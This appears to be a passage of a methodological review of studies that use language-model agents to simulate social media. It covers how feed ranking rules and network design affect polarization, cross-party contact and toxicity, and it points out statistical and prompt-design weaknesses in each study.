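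With more than two parties, the researcher also has to decide which parties count as the other side. If someone rates her own party 80, its coalition partner 70 and its main rival 10, the gap is 40 if the other two are averaged and 70 if only the rival counts. The review *Measuring affective polarization* (2026) warns that other seemingly harmless choices, such as whether people rate ordinary voters or engaged ideologues, can change results substantially.

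To find out whether a ranking rule changed simulated users' warmth, a researcher has to question them both before and after the run, and include their experiences on the network in the prompt. Michailidis and colleagues gave their questionnaire before the run, entering the persona afresh for each question. This suited their purpose, which was to test the personas. But repeating the questionnaire in the same way after the run could not detect any effect of the feed, because the prompt would contain nothing the user had read.

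### Divided on one record but not on another

Beliefs and ties can change separately. In the persona experiment by Michailidis and colleagues, deleting the love and hate lines narrowed the thermometer gap but left cross-party ties unchanged. In the simulations by Zhao and colleagues, content-based recommendation tended to divide ties before opinions.

Exchanges can differ from both. The E-I index also works for them, with replies in place of ties, but the chance baseline is different because people can reply only to what they see. If 10% of the posts in a feed come from opponents and users reply without regard to party, 10% of replies go to opponents and the index is −0.80, which reflects the makeup of the feed rather than the users' preferences. A researcher can separate the two by also calculating the index for exposures and comparing it with the index for replies.

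Replies between communities are not necessarily a sign of healthy debate. Salloum and colleagues restrict their measures to networks in which a link means something positive, such as friendship or endorsement, but replies do not meet that condition. If members of two parties followed only their own side but constantly insulted each other in replies, the E-I index would be near −1 for follows and perhaps above 0 for replies. Only a measure of tone could distinguish these replies from a friendly debate.

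### Which measure for which question

| Question | Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Have opinions moved apart? | Variance | A plot of the opinions, or separation and dispersion |
| Have users become more extreme? | Mean distance from neutral | The average opinion, in case everyone moved the same way |
| Do the parties follow each other less? | E-I index for ties | Its value under random mixing, and the number of users without ties |
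| Do users answer opponents less often? | E-I index for exchanges | The same index for exposures, and the tone of the replies |
| Has the network split along an unexpected line? | Highest modularity an algorithm can find | The average for shuffled networks |
| Do the parties like each other less? | Thermometer gap, before and after the run | The two ratings separately |

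## What changing the ranking rule does to contact and tone

Törnberg and colleagues began this line of work with a study that changed only the feed and kept the users, their ties and the day's news the same. They built 500 users from respondents to the 2020 ANES who said they used Twitter. GPT-3.5 wrote the users' posts, and each run covered roughly one day, 1 July 2020. A bridging rule did much better than two engagement rankings. Two years later, Larooij and Törnberg tried six changes on a platform where users could form new ties, and most of the changes brought little improvement.

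### One day under three feeds

Each user who posted received 15 news stories from outlets the corresponding survey respondent followed, chose one and shared it with a comment. Other users then visited one at a time to like and comment on posts, and frequent social media users visited more often. One of the two engagement rankings covered only posts from accounts the user followed, which mostly shared the user's politics. The other, the open feed, covered everyone's posts. The bridging feed also covered everyone's posts but ranked them by likes from political opponents.

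| Feed | Toxicity | E-I index, comments | Comments that cross party lines | E-I index, likes | Likes that cross party lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts | 0.09 | −0.89 | 5.5% | −0.97 | 1.5% |
| Open | 0.13 | −0.70 | 15% | −0.78 | 11% |
| Bridging | 0.07 | 0.33 | 66.5% | −0.18 | 41% |

The toxicity score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from Perspective API, a program that estimates how rude or disrespectful a text is. The percentages are calculated from the E-I index, with the crossing share equal to (1 + E-I)/2.

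The open feed brought more contact between the parties and made the tone nearly 50% more toxic. After reading the posts, Törnberg and colleagues suggest that users replied angrily to upsetting posts from the other party. Each angry comment counted as engagement, so the feed showed the post to more people likely to be upset by it. The bridging rule ignores comments, and the prompt told users to like only what they endorsed, so angering opponents does not raise a post's ranking. The posts that rose under this rule were about subjects that cut across party lines, such as LGBTQ representation in country music.

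Part of this mechanism came from the prompt, which told every commenting user to pick a post they would react to emotionally, out of strong agreement or disagreement, and permitted swearing, threats and personal attacks. Most people scroll past most posts. If the simulated users had been less inclined to quarrel, the open feed would probably have been calmer, and the bridging rule would have had less anger to remove. Toxicity in the open feed did match the average for English-language tweets from the United States, but a language model that is too polite and a prompt that invites too much abuse could offset each other and produce a realistic average.

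The index of 0.33 for comments is odd for a different reason. Users answered opponents about twice as often as their own side, which few people do. Party sizes may explain some of this. The sample had more Democrats than Republicans, so a Republican's post had more opponents who could like it, and a rule that counts opponents' likes would tend to put Republican posts at the top. Suppose 60% of partisans are Democrats, the top posts are all by Republicans, and everyone comments equally often. Then 60% of comments cross party lines and the index is 0.20, even though nobody has sought out an opponent. The paper does not report an E-I index for exposures, which would show how much of the 0.33 arose this way.

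The cross-party figures also probably reflect well under 150 users, because the run stopped when about 30% of the 500 had liked or commented, and most of the 500 had no party. The paper gives one figure per feed with no margin of error. The difference between −0.70 and 0.33 is unlikely to be chance, but the one between 0.09 and 0.07 could easily be noise. Törnberg and colleagues planned to have people judge the tone of the texts later, but so far had relied only on the software, which scores a polite but irrelevant reply as highly as a polite argument. The simulated users also had no time to learn what the feed rewarded, whereas users on a real platform would soon start writing to get likes from opponents.

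### Two other tests of tone

Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, found that changing the feed on Y Social had no significant effect. One feed showed recent posts from followed accounts, ranked by popularity, plus a few from accounts the user didn't follow. The other drew posts at random from the whole platform. They took the political coalitions, activity levels and usual toxicity of their 100 simulated users from tweets about the 2022 Italian election, and ran each setting ten times for 21 simulated days.

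Simulated replies seemed to match real ones better under the popularity feed. With the smaller of two language models, the share of replies that stayed inside each coalition had a median correlation of 0.85 with the Twitter data, compared with 0.60 under the random feed. However, each correlation used only four points, one per coalition, so it had to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. About 91% of the runs across all settings fell short of that threshold, and for toxicity the figure was 97–98%.

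The design limited how much the feed could affect users. Every prompt for a post or comment specified how toxic the text should be, so users got the same instructions however hostile the posts around them were. Users began with either no ties or ties to everyone, and in the second case both feeds drew on much the same posts. Opinions drifted towards neutral under both feeds, as in the experiment by Yazici and colleagues. Composta and colleagues suggest that 21 days may have been too short for the feeds' effects to appear. Their null result is therefore weak evidence that feeds have no effect.

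A feed can also reward emotion directly. *twony* (Münker and Rettinger, 2025) presents a small browser-based simulation with personas that a language model wrote from the tweets of politically engaged users. A classifier scores each post for positive emotions (joy, optimism and trust) and negative ones (anger, fear and pessimism). The emotional ranking combines the two totals, each with a weight that the person running the demonstration can set between −1 and 1. By default, strong emotion of either kind raises a post, so an angry post with a negative total of 0.8 ranks above a cheerful one with a positive total of 0.6. Setting the negative weight to −1 reverses the order. The alternative to this ranking is a chronological feed.

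Münker and Rettinger expected emotion to build up as users who read emotional posts wrote more of them. They write that the prototype shows how ranking emotional posts higher can amplify emotion, but they report no measurements and did not compare the simulated users with real people. All users receive the same feed and are connected to everyone else, so the prototype cannot show whether emotional ranking separates a population into communities. The prototype is useful mainly for teaching, one of the purposes they propose.

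### A platform where the ties grow

None of these studies shows what a feed does to the network over a long period. Larooij and Törnberg built their platform to fill that gap. Its users formed ties by following people whose posts they had reposted. They could also post about news headlines, but they could not like or comment. GPT-4o-mini made the decisions for all 500 users, each of whom had about 20 turns per run.

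Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the platform's problems arose without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation. Yet only five of the ten posts in each feed came from followed accounts. The other five came from strangers, and the platform favoured posts with many reposts, so the base platform already used a simple engagement ranking for half of every feed.

Three problems appeared in the base runs:

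- *Segregation.* The average E-I index of −0.84 came from five runs, which ranged from −0.89 to −0.74.
- *Concentrated attention.* The top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of all reposts.
- *Louder extremes.* More partisan users had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11) and reposts (0.09). A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the variation in followers.

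The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one user out of many has everything. If four users have 2, 3, 3 and 4 followers, it is 0.125, and if one of them has all 12, it is 0.75. The researchers' coefficient averaged 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts.

Some of this inequality would arise by chance. There were about 1.1 reposts per post, so if each repost had gone to a random post, many posts would still have had none and the coefficient would have been about 0.50. With 6.9 followers per user, random following would have given a coefficient of about 0.21.

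### Six changes and their effects

Four of the changes replaced the rule for choosing the five posts from strangers, and two hid information from users. Larooij and Törnberg ran each change five times. The table shows the averages, or Larooij and Törnberg's description of the effect where they state no number in the text.

| Change | Most followers of any user | Most reposts of any post | Segregation | Concentration | Link between partisanship and attention |
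|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base platform) | 203 | 243 | −0.84 | 0.83 followers, 0.94 reposts | 0.11 followers, 0.09 reposts |
| Newest first | 56 | 57 | No reduction | 0.51 followers, 0.73 reposts | Stronger |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | 121 | No measurable effect | Lower | No measurable effect |
| Favour posts from political opponents | 188 | 181 | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
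| Favour posts that score well for empathy and reasoning | 168 | 180 | −0.74 | Slightly higher | Much weaker |
| Hide repost and follower counts | 190 | 169 | Minimal effect | Minimal effect | Minimal effect |
| Hide biographies | 192 | 200 | Minimal effect | Slightly higher | Minimal effect |

Showing the newest posts first reduced concentration by far the most. It removed about half of the excess over the chance levels of 0.21 for followers and 0.50 for reposts. Chronological order breaks the loop created by the engagement ranking, in which a post with a few early reposts reached more strangers, who reposted it further.

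It also strengthened the correlation between partisanship and attention. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when no algorithm selects the posts around them. The way the correlation is calculated could also explain the increase. It measures partisans' lead relative to the overall spread of follower counts, and much of that spread came from a few users with very large followings. If the spread halved and the partisans' lead stayed the same, the correlation would double. It is therefore unclear whether extreme users gained anything in absolute terms.

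Favouring posts from opponents had almost no effect, because users saw them and kept reposting their own side. Hiding the counts made users more active without changing the structure. Users reposted in 58.6% of turns, up from 52.5%, and chose to follow more often (81.5%, up from 73.6%). In the reasons the language model gave for its choices, users often judged an account's influence by its follower count, so hiding the count removed one reason not to follow an account.

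The rule that scored posts for empathy and reasoning was the only one that noticeably reduced segregation. Cross-party ties rose from about 8% to 13% of all ties on average, matching the least segregated of the five base runs. Attention also became slightly more concentrated, which Larooij and Törnberg attribute to a narrow set of high-scoring posts. Some of this increase may instead be due to a sparser network, which tends to have a higher Gini coefficient even when no user is favoured. Users under this rule had 5.9 followers on average, the lowest figure in the study.

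Larooij and Törnberg call these effects upper bounds, because no commercial platform would apply such rules so strictly. But the four ranking changes left half of each feed untouched, and a rule that covered the whole feed might have larger effects.

### Why bridging looks better in one study than in the other

The two studies use the name "bridging" for different rules and measure different things. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* uses the term "diverse approval" for the kind of bridging that Törnberg and colleagues tried, which favours posts that opponents approve of. In the later study, a program scored the text of each post without counting anyone's approval. A thoughtful post that only Democrats like would do well under the later rule and badly under the earlier one.

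| | Törnberg and colleagues | Larooij and Törnberg |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging rule | Likes from the opposing party | Text scores for empathy and reasoning |
| Part of the feed it ranks | All | Half |
| What users can do | Post, like, comment | Post, repost, follow |
| Ties | Fixed | Grow during the run |
| Duration | About one day, 30% of users active | 10,000 steps |
| Outcomes | Toxicity, party of the people users like and answer | Ties, concentration, link between partisanship and attention |

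A ranking rule can change whom users answer within minutes, since they can only answer what they see. Ties are slower to change. In the later study, a user had to see an opponent's post, repost it and then follow the author, and partisan users could decline to repost or to follow. If bridging made users more likely to see opponents' posts but no more likely to repost what they saw or to follow the author after reposting, its effect on the network would be small even where its effect on conversation was large.

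The results are therefore compatible. A platform could have friendlier exchanges between the parties while its ties remain almost as segregated. The early study could not have detected the concentration of followers because its ties were fixed, and the later study did not measure tone. The obvious way to connect the two would be to run the diverse-approval rule on the growing network with likes and comments switched on, but no one has done this yet.

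### If the problems appear without an algorithm

Larooij and Törnberg trace the three problems to the way the network grows. Each repost shows the original poster to new readers, some of whom will follow them. Because people tend to repost emotional and partisan content, those who post it become more visible. On this view, changing the ranking leaves the cycle in place, and improvement would require rethinking how reposting and following work. They say this challenges the belief that algorithms are mainly to blame, though they call their findings a starting point rather than a definitive conclusion. The paper was still a preprint when Michailidis and colleagues, who include Törnberg, cited it in October 2026.

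The inference has a logical gap, because a ranking rule can worsen segregation on one platform even if another becomes segregated without any ranking rule. To find out how much a rule contributes, researchers have to compare runs with and without it. In this study, comparing the base platform with newest first suggests that the engagement ranking contributed little to segregation but accounted for about half of the excess concentration, one of the three problems.

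Experiments on real platforms also suggest that the ranking rule can do harm. The Science Media Centre's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) summarises an experiment on X in which switching the algorithmic feed on shifted users' opinions, but switching it off had no comparable effect. A small effect from removing an algorithm therefore does not prove that introducing it was harmless. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes a test on Bluesky in which engagement ranking amplified moral and emotional posts and posts favouring the reader's own group.

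The segregation that persisted under newest-first ranking was the best evidence for blaming the architecture. But the persona experiment by Michailidis and colleagues showed that segregation and the advantage of extreme users depend heavily on how the personas are worded. The experiment did not measure the concentration of attention, the problem that changed most with the ranking rule.

The personas may also explain why the feed that favoured opponents had so little effect. A fairer test would use personas without the partisan lines to compare that feed with a chronological one.

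Michailidis and colleagues conclude that claims about architecture require varying the architecture while keeping the personas fixed. None of the six changes did this, since users could post, repost and follow in every run. A direct test would let users follow people without having reposted them, or remove reposting. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ask for stronger checks on claims about causes than on exploratory results, and for the strongest checks on claims about interventions. Larooij and Törnberg repeated the base runs with a Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 and found the same broad pattern, but they did not repeat the runs with the six changes.

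### Segregation with no feed at all

A later model avoids two of these objections because it has neither a ranking rule nor personas. In *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity*, Törnberg (2026) randomly assigns 2,000 users, each with one of two fixed opinions, to 20 communities. On their turn, a user meets ten random members of their community. If the share who agree with the user is at or below a threshold θ, the user moves to another random community.

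The outcome depends strongly on whether a user who meets only one ally stays or leaves. In an evenly mixed community, the chance that none of the ten agrees with the user is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and the chance that at most one agrees is 11 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1.1%. If the community stays mixed, a user who leaves only when completely alone has about a 5% chance of moving at least once over 50 turns. A user who also leaves after meeting only one ally has about a 42% chance. Each departure makes the user's opinion rarer in the old community, so others who share it become more likely to leave too. In the simulations, segregation began to rise steeply at a threshold of about 0.1 and was almost complete just above it, even though the users would have tolerated being heavily outnumbered.

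Adding personalisation to this model could reduce segregation. Users who see more people like themselves are dissatisfied less often, so fewer leave and mixed communities last longer. A platform that forced more disagreement on its users could therefore end up more segregated.

Törnberg also examined comments from 2007 to 2015 in r/MensRights, a Reddit community, and found that members whose language differed more from what was typical there were more likely to leave. This fits the model's assumption about departures, though it does not show that disagreement caused them. The model shows more clearly than the earlier study that segregation can arise without an algorithm, but it does not show how much of the segregation on Facebook or X arose this way. It also describes groups that people join and leave, such as forums, whereas a user who follows individual accounts can drop one annoying person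 and keep the rest.

*Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) varies the two suspected causes, architecture and ranking, separately. It simulates four architectures, modelled on Reddit, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok, and runs each with a chronological and a popularity ranking. It measures information quality, so it does not settle what causes segregation or hostility. But it concludes that a ranking rule's influence depends on the platform's architecture. If the same holds for contact and tone, a rule that works on one platform may do nothing on another, and researchers will have to test each combination of rule and architecture.

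## How simulated populations split into opposed camps

The users in Törnberg's model never change their minds, so its communities become one-sided only because users leave. When language-model users can also change their opinions, some simulated populations split into two distant camps and others end in near agreement. The outcome depends heavily on who talks to whom, what they discuss and the prompt's wording on changing one's mind.

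### New ties or extra readers

*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) compares how recommending new ties and showing posts to extra readers affect opinions. The researchers had 100 simulated users discuss remote work for 200 steps. Each user had an opinion between −1 and 1, a level of stubbornness and about five ties. At each step one user wrote a post, and everyone who received it chose a new stance. To test new ties, the researchers added 200 before the run, as if users had accepted every suggestion. To test extra readers, they showed each post to four more users. They chose the new ties and extra readers either by shared contacts or by a score that combined closeness in the network with similarity of opinion, which made four conditions. They ran these and a baseline without recommendation ten times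 each, starting all five conditions with the same network and users in each run.

Polarisation, measured as the variance of opinions, ended at 0.64 in the baseline. Two equal camps at −0.8 and 0.8 would have the same variance, and the average distance from neutral was also 0.80. The table shows how much each kind of recommendation raised both figures.

| Recommendation | Polarisation, full run | Polarisation, equal exposures | Distance from neutral, full run | Distance from neutral, equal exposures |
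|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ties, by shared contacts | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| New ties, by network and opinion | +0.05 to +0.12 | +0.05 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| Extra readers, by shared contacts | +0.05 to +0.12 | +0.04 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Extra readers, by network and opinion | +0.12 | +0.08 | +0.11 | +0.07 |

All the rises over the full run were statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise because there were only ten runs. The 95% interval for the largest rise in polarisation is 0.044 to 0.206.

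The population split even without recommendation. Members of the same community started with similar opinions, assigned in a way that implies an initial variance of roughly 0.15. Most of the increase in variance therefore came from users reading their like-minded neighbours, and recommendation added a smaller amount.

### How much of the effect is volume

Recommendation also made users read more. Adding 200 ties gives each of the 100 users four more contacts on average, so a post reaches about nine people instead of five. Showing each post to four extra readers has the same effect. If every exposure has some chance of making a reader more extreme, 1.8 times as many exposures will move the population further in 200 steps, even if the platform picks the readers at random.

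To test this, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues stopped each recommendation run once it had produced as many exposures as the baseline did in 200 steps. This happened after 113 steps on average, close to the 111 expected from the five-to-nine ratio. In the columns for equal exposures, the largest rise in polarisation is a third smaller, and the rises in distance from neutral are roughly half as large in most conditions.

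Volume therefore seems to cause part of the effect. The evidence that the choice of readers causes the rest is weak. Polarisation varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.15, and the paper reports no significance test for the matched comparison. Stopping early also left the recommendation runs with about 113 posts, compared with 200 in the baseline. A cleaner control would show each post to four extra users chosen at random. The numbers of posts and exposures would then be the same, and any remaining difference would come from the selection.

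Recommending more posts generally made opinions diverge faster, but recommending a very large number sometimes led to less polarisation at the end than recommending a moderate number. The researchers suggest that this was because the additional posts had begun to reach people who disagreed.

The main pattern held on a second type of network, made up of five separate blocks of 20 users, where polarisation rose by 0.072 to 0.144 from a baseline of 0.60. It also held in most runs with other topics, such as public transport and online shopping, and with other language models.

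### How users react to a single post

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues also tested the simulated users outside the network. In one test, a sender with an opinion of 0.6 addressed readers with opinions of −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6. A polite post in favour of remote work moved them 0.23 towards the sender on average. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anyone who disagreed wasn't paying attention, the average move fell to 0.06, and the share of readers who moved towards the sender fell from 53% to 27%.

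A larger set of tests varied the sender's opinion, the reader's opinion and the reader's stubbornness. Readers changed their minds most often when the sender's opinion was 0.4 to 0.6 away from their own. At the maximum distance of 2, they changed their minds only 8% to 24% of the time, depending on the language model. This resembles bounded confidence, except that influence declines gradually with distance instead of stopping at a sharp threshold.

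| | DeepSeek | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved further towards their own side after an opposing post | 27% | 31% | 40% |
| Became more extreme after a milder post from their own side | 18% | 22% | 23% |
| Average drift per reaction | 0.029 against remote work | 0.022 in favour | None detected |

A user in the baseline receives about ten posts during a run, so even this small drift per post would add up to between 0.2 and 0.3 if it stayed constant. That is more than any effect of recommendation on the average distance from neutral.

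Some of these reactions came from the researchers' instructions. In the prompt, they told users that an agreeing post could strengthen their view, and that an opposing post could provoke "pushback", especially if it felt extreme, preachy or dismissive. They also told users not to move automatically towards neutrality or compromise. The sentence about not paying attention is dismissive, so the drop from 0.23 to 0.06 partly follows from the prompt. The figures of 27% to 40% likewise measure how often a model picked a reaction that the researchers had described to it, so they do not show that language models resist opponents unprompted. Repeating the tests without these instructions would show how much of the polarisation in the network they caused.

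### Letting users choose their partners

The larger study by Piao, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, did not suggest to its 1,000 simulated users that they push back. Each user's persona consisted only of an opinion on one issue, on a five-point scale from left to right. Most runs used GPT-3.5. An earlier version, *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (2025), includes the prompts.

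In each round, a user wrote a short message supporting its current opinion. The model then predicted whether the user would enjoy continuing to talk to a particular contact. If not, the program assigned a random new partner. The user tried to persuade that partner, read the messages from its own contacts, and chose one of the five opinions again.

The share of neutral users fell from 40% at the start to 22.5% by the end in discussions of the political parties, 5.1% on an abortion ban and 0.4% on gun control. The remaining users split into a left-leaning and a right-leaning camp. Exchanges within a camp rose to between 48.5% and 88.3% of all exchanges, depending on the issue. Modularity between the two camps exceeded 0.3 on gun control and abortion.

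The wording of the prompts may have helped to move users away from neutral positions. Every user was described as someone who cared about the issue, and the prompt for the last step asked whether the messages had persuaded the user "to decide your tendency". A real person with no strong view on gun control would more often ignore the subject.

The left-leaning camp was larger on all three issues. To find out why, Piao and colleagues paired users who already agreed and let them exchange a single message. Some right-leaning users switched to the left after hearing an argument for their own side, but no left-leaning users switched to the right. The researchers then made the model check whether each message fitted the user's opinion and whether each change of opinion was plausible, and try again if either check failed. With these checks, the two camps ended up about equal in size.

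That balance required heavy correction. According to the earlier version, more than 60% of opinion updates triggered at least one retry, and a user who kept failing the check stayed inactive for that step. Checking every change of opinion may also make users more stubborn, which could preserve a right-leaning camp by keeping its members at their initial opinions.

In the most informative test, users could not choose whom to talk to. When they could talk only to their original contacts, or only to random people, about 75% of them ended up in one camp, so the two camps were no longer balanced.

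### Trying to undo the split

Piao and colleagues then took a population that had split over the political parties and changed one thing at a time for a few rounds. Some percentages in the table are the differences they report divided by the level in the unchanged run.

| Change | Fall in polarisation | Fall in exchanges within a camp |
|---|---|---|
| Random partners | 3% | 41% |
| Messages only from moderate opponents | 2% | 100% |
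| Prompt to talk to people with different views | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Prompt to be open-minded when reading | 11.8% | 7% |
| A neutral influencer who writes to everyone | 8.8% | 8% |

Piao and colleagues conclude that, in their system, open-mindedness and access to different views reduce polarisation more than rearranging the network does. The comparison is biased towards open-mindedness, though, because they create it by telling the model, just as it chooses an opinion, that the user has no confirmation bias (the tendency to accept what fits one's existing views and discount the rest). This mainly tests whether the model follows instructions. A platform can change whom its users meet, but it cannot remove their confirmation bias with an instruction.

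The statistics are also weaker than they look. Each comparison treats six consecutive rounds of one run as separate observations, but every round starts from the opinions of the round before. The small p-values are therefore little evidence about whether a second run would give the same result. Polarisation here means the average distance from neutral, which can be equally high whether users form two camps or one. Random partners lowered it only among right-leaning users, which looks more like the start of a one-camp majority than a reconciliation.

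In a further experiment, researchers showed simulated users an invented study linking open-mindedness to success in life and asked them to explain the link. This alone had no significant effect on polarisation (a drop of about 1%), because most users were still hearing from their own side. When users heard only from opponents, those who had read the study moderated their opinions more than those who had not (p = 0.042). Exposure to opposing posts and willingness to listen may therefore each have little effect without the other.

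### Populations that end in agreement

In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found nearly the opposite. They gave detailed personas to ten users simulated with GPT-3.5 and spread them evenly across a five-point opinion scale from −2 to 2. At each of 100 steps, a random user wrote a tweet and another random user responded. A separate program rated the response on the same scale.

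All 15 topics, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy or whether the sky is blue on a sunny day, had a known answer. For each topic, the researchers ran one version in which users discussed a true claim and another with a false claim. The spread of opinions (standard deviation) was 1.49 at the start.

| Claim | Instruction about confirmation bias | Average final opinion | Final spread |
|---|---|---|---|
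| False | None | −1.33 | 0.60 |
| False | Weak | −0.96 | 0.87 |
| False | Strong | −0.90 | 1.24 |
| True | None | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| True | Weak | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| True | Strong | −0.10 | 1.52 |

Without an instruction to be biased, the simulated users converged towards the accurate view whatever their personas. They did so most firmly on false claims about science (an average of −1.70 and a spread of 0.27), which makes them poor stand-ins for people who reject climate science. Much more disagreement remained with the strong instruction, which told them to dismiss anything that contradicted their beliefs.

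The final spread of opinions on true claims was almost the same as the initial one, although Chuang and colleagues describe this as fragmentation. Users who dismiss every contrary message stay where they began. The instruction therefore prevented agreement but did not necessarily push users further apart. In the study by Piao and colleagues, by contrast, users started near the middle and moved outwards.

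Simulated users can come to agree even when there is no correct answer. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, describes an experiment in which language-model users chose between two meaningless options and came to agree without being rewarded or told to do so. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that such conformity can also lead models to adopt incorrect answers. Bin Tareaf cites a study of debates among identical simulated users that traced their convergence to a bias in how they accept and reject arguments, not to flattery.

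### Which choices produce which outcome

| | Chuang and colleagues | Piao and colleagues | Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Facts | Mostly contested political issues | Everyday preferences |
| Who talks to whom | Random pairs | Users keep or drop partners | Fixed ties, with or without recommendation |
| Starting opinions | Spread evenly | Mostly neutral or moderate, placed at random | Similar within each community |
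| Advice on changing one's mind | None, or confirmation bias | Persuade others and decide | Reinforcement, persuasion and pushback |
| Outcome | Near agreement, unless told to be biased | Two camps | Two camps, further apart with recommendation |

Where like-minded users sit in the network explains much of the difference between the results in this table. Fixed ties led to a one-camp majority in the study by Piao and colleagues but to lasting division in that by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues. One likely reason is that Piao and colleagues scattered opinions at random across the network, so few users began among like-minded neighbours, while Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues placed like-minded users next to each other. Users who mostly hear from their own side, whether by choice or by design, can strengthen each other's views. When users hear from everyone, the leaning shared by all copies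 of a language model can move the whole population in one direction.

The subject probably matters less than it appears. Piao and colleagues report that their pattern also held when the subject was whether the Earth is flat, a question with as clear an answer as any used by Chuang and colleagues. But no one has run the two designs with the same model and prompts while changing only the choice of partner, so the explanation based on partner choice is an inference from studies that differ in several ways.

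The number of users is one of those differences. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction can magnify a model's biases, create new ones or reverse its preferences, and that these effects do not grow in proportion to group size. A simulation with ten users may therefore behave differently from one with a thousand, even under identical rules. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024) also found that the number of users in a discussion had a significant effect, as did their starting opinions, their personas and whether they gave reasons.

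*Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) offers the broadest evidence that one kind of simulated user can produce either polarisation or consensus. It covers more than 10,000 communities of language-model users who discussed mathematics questions and political statements. Their behaviour fell into three patterns: indifference, polarisation and consensus. A model borrowed from physics, in which users tend to choose the opinion that puts them under less social pressure, used only the starting opinions to predict how individual users' opinions would change. In the fitted model, users were pulled towards each other's opinions more strongly than they were pushed away, which favours consensus.

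### A network of language-model accounts outside the laboratory

Chirper.ai is a social network populated by language-model accounts, where researchers do not set the starting opinions or decide when the run ends. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics in Large Language Model Agents* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed a year of its activity, covering about 7 million posts and interactions among 32,000 accounts. Similar accounts tended to connect, and connected accounts influenced one another, as people do.

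This supports the finding by Piao and colleagues that language-model users sort themselves by similarity, since the same sorting appears on a platform that nobody built to test for it. But no second copy of Chirper.ai ran with a different feed, so the data cannot show how much of the sorting came from the accounts' choices and how much from the platform's recommendations.

Hashemi and Macy also found that toxic posting among the language models had a different structure from toxic posting among people. A network of language models can thus resemble a human one in who connects with whom but differ in how hostility occurs, so a realistic pattern of ties is not enough to show that the conversations are realistic.

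### What applies to people

Piao and colleagues compared their simulated users with people in several ways, including how much of their content came from like-minded sources. In a study of Facebook that they cite, the median user received 50.4% of content from such sources, and 20.6% of users received more than three quarters of it from them. The simulated figures were 48.2% and 29.1%. These results are similar, but they could have different causes, because Facebook has a feed, a history and hundreds of subjects, and the simulation had none of these.

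Piao and colleagues compared the sizes of their simulated political opinion camps with those in three Twitter datasets. The sizes differed by an average of 0.21, which they call small because human datasets differ from one another by 0.45. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because many different simulations would pass when the human figures vary that much.

The size of any backfire effect is the most important unknown for a platform that wants to show people more opposing posts. Researchers disagree about whether backfire is common among real people. Research cited by Piao and colleagues finds that persuasive information usually moves different groups in the same direction. Their own simulation showed backfire in only 0.82% to 2.12% of users, while Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues found it in 27% to 40% of reactions to opposing posts. The two measures differ, but a platform cannot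 use simulations with results this far apart to predict what real readers would do.

The studies suggest mechanisms to test in human communities. A recommender might polarise people partly by making them read more, so an experiment on real users should record how many posts people saw as well as whose. A good argument might lose most of its persuasive effect if the writer expresses contempt. People who can easily drop contacts who disagree might form camps that people with fixed contacts would not. Piao and colleagues call the results of their interventions "hypothesis-generating", and the published title of their paper no longer contains "human-like".

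The direction in which a simulated population drifts is evidence only about the language model, not about which way a human electorate would move under the same feed. In the experiments by Piao and colleagues, users built on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and ChatGLM leaned left, and those built on Llama-3 leaned right. In the communities that Zou describes, political discussion often moved opinion to the right.

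## Why single replies cannot measure a thread

Münker and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one-turn interactions (single posts and replies), so they could not assess whether users separate into communities, or anything else that takes a whole thread to develop. (A thread is a post, its replies and the replies to those replies.) The same limit applies to much of the evidence on how realistic simulated users are. Their formal model allows measures that span threads, but their experiments did not use any. In the follow-up study, Schwager and colleagues kept this limit by removing every reply to a reply from their data, and they left stability over several turns to future work.

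### The untested update

In a one-turn test, the state a contains a real person's past exchanges. The researcher adds one real post, the behaviour b produces a reply, and a program compares that reply with the one the person wrote. The next test item starts from another real history, so the simulated user never has to continue from its own reply.

In a simulation, the update u adds generated messages to the state, so from the second round on, b has to write from a state that contains them. After ten rounds, Ana's state may hold five of her own posts about cyclists and five insults from Ben, none of which a person wrote. A low error on single replies is evidence that b works on real histories, but not that it works on histories the simulation has produced.

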